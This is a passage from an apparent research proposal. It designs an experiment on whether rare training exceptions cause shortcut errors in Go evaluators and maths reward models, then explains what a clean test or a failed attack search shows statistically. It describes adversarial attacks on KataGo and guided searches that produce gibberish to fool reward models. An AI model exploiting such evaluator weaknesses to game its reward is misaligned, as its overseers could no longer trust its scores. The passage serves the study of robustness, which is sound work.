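The researchers would train networks with exceptions making up 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the training examples, using five random seeds at each level. For comparison, they would train the same number of networks on equally unusual examples for which the shortcut gives the right answer. These could be Go positions with rings broken by one stone, or correct solutions, in the usual format, to rare kinds of maths problem. All the networks for a task would have the same architecture, the same number of training examples and about the same accuracy on ordinary cases.

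Half of the Go networks would train on self-play games that start from the chosen positions, and the other half would train on similar positions labelled by an exact solver. This would distinguish errors caused by too few exceptions from errors caused by the wrong labels that self-play can produce.

The researchers would keep one family of exceptions out of training, such as rings at the side of the board or wrong solutions to geometry problems, and test each network on 1,000 of these exceptions. They would then train a new attacker against each network, using 10% of that network's training compute. The people running the attacks would not be told how each network had been trained.

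The experimenters would commit to a prediction before starting. If rare exceptions are a shared cause, raising their share from 0.01% to 1% should at least halve the errors on the unseen family in both Go and maths. The comparison networks should improve much less, and the networks with more exceptions should be harder for attackers to exploit.

If the errors halved in maths or Go but not both, that would count against a shared cause. If the comparison networks improved just as much, any unusual data would seem to help, whether or not it contradicted the shortcut. If only the self-play networks kept the error, the problem would lie in self-play. If errors on the unseen family fell but new attacks remained just as easy, training would have fixed one more set of examples without making the evaluator robust.

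There is some reason to expect the prediction to fail in Go, because nine rounds of defence did not protect KataGo against new ring attacks, but this experiment would use more varied rings. The researchers would have created the reward model's shortcut themselves, so a positive result would show that rare exceptions can cause such errors, but not that they caused the errors in existing reward models.

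### What it means to find no errors

If an evaluator completes n random trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 10,000 such trials put the rate below about 0.03%. This bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If a vulnerable ring arose in one ordinary Go game in 10,000, a tester who watched 10,000 games would have a 37% chance of never seeing one, even though an adversary can produce one in nearly every game.

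The limit also doesn't show how easily a guided search would find a failure. If the evaluator failed on 0.03% of a trillion equally likely inputs, it would fail on 300 million of them, and an attacker may need only one. The gibberish that fooled reward models, for example, came only from a guided search.

A guided search that finds nothing is more informative, but it may have stopped too early. Gleave's team considered cancelling the run that later found the ring attack, and let it continue only because they had idle processors.

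Testers can estimate how much a failed search means by planting known flaws in copies of the evaluator and running the same search on them. Suppose it finds 80% of the planted flaws, and the testers initially thought there was a 50% chance that the real evaluator had a flaw of this kind. If the search then finds nothing in the real evaluator, the chance of a flaw falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

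This calculation assumes that a real flaw would be about as hard to find as the planted ones.
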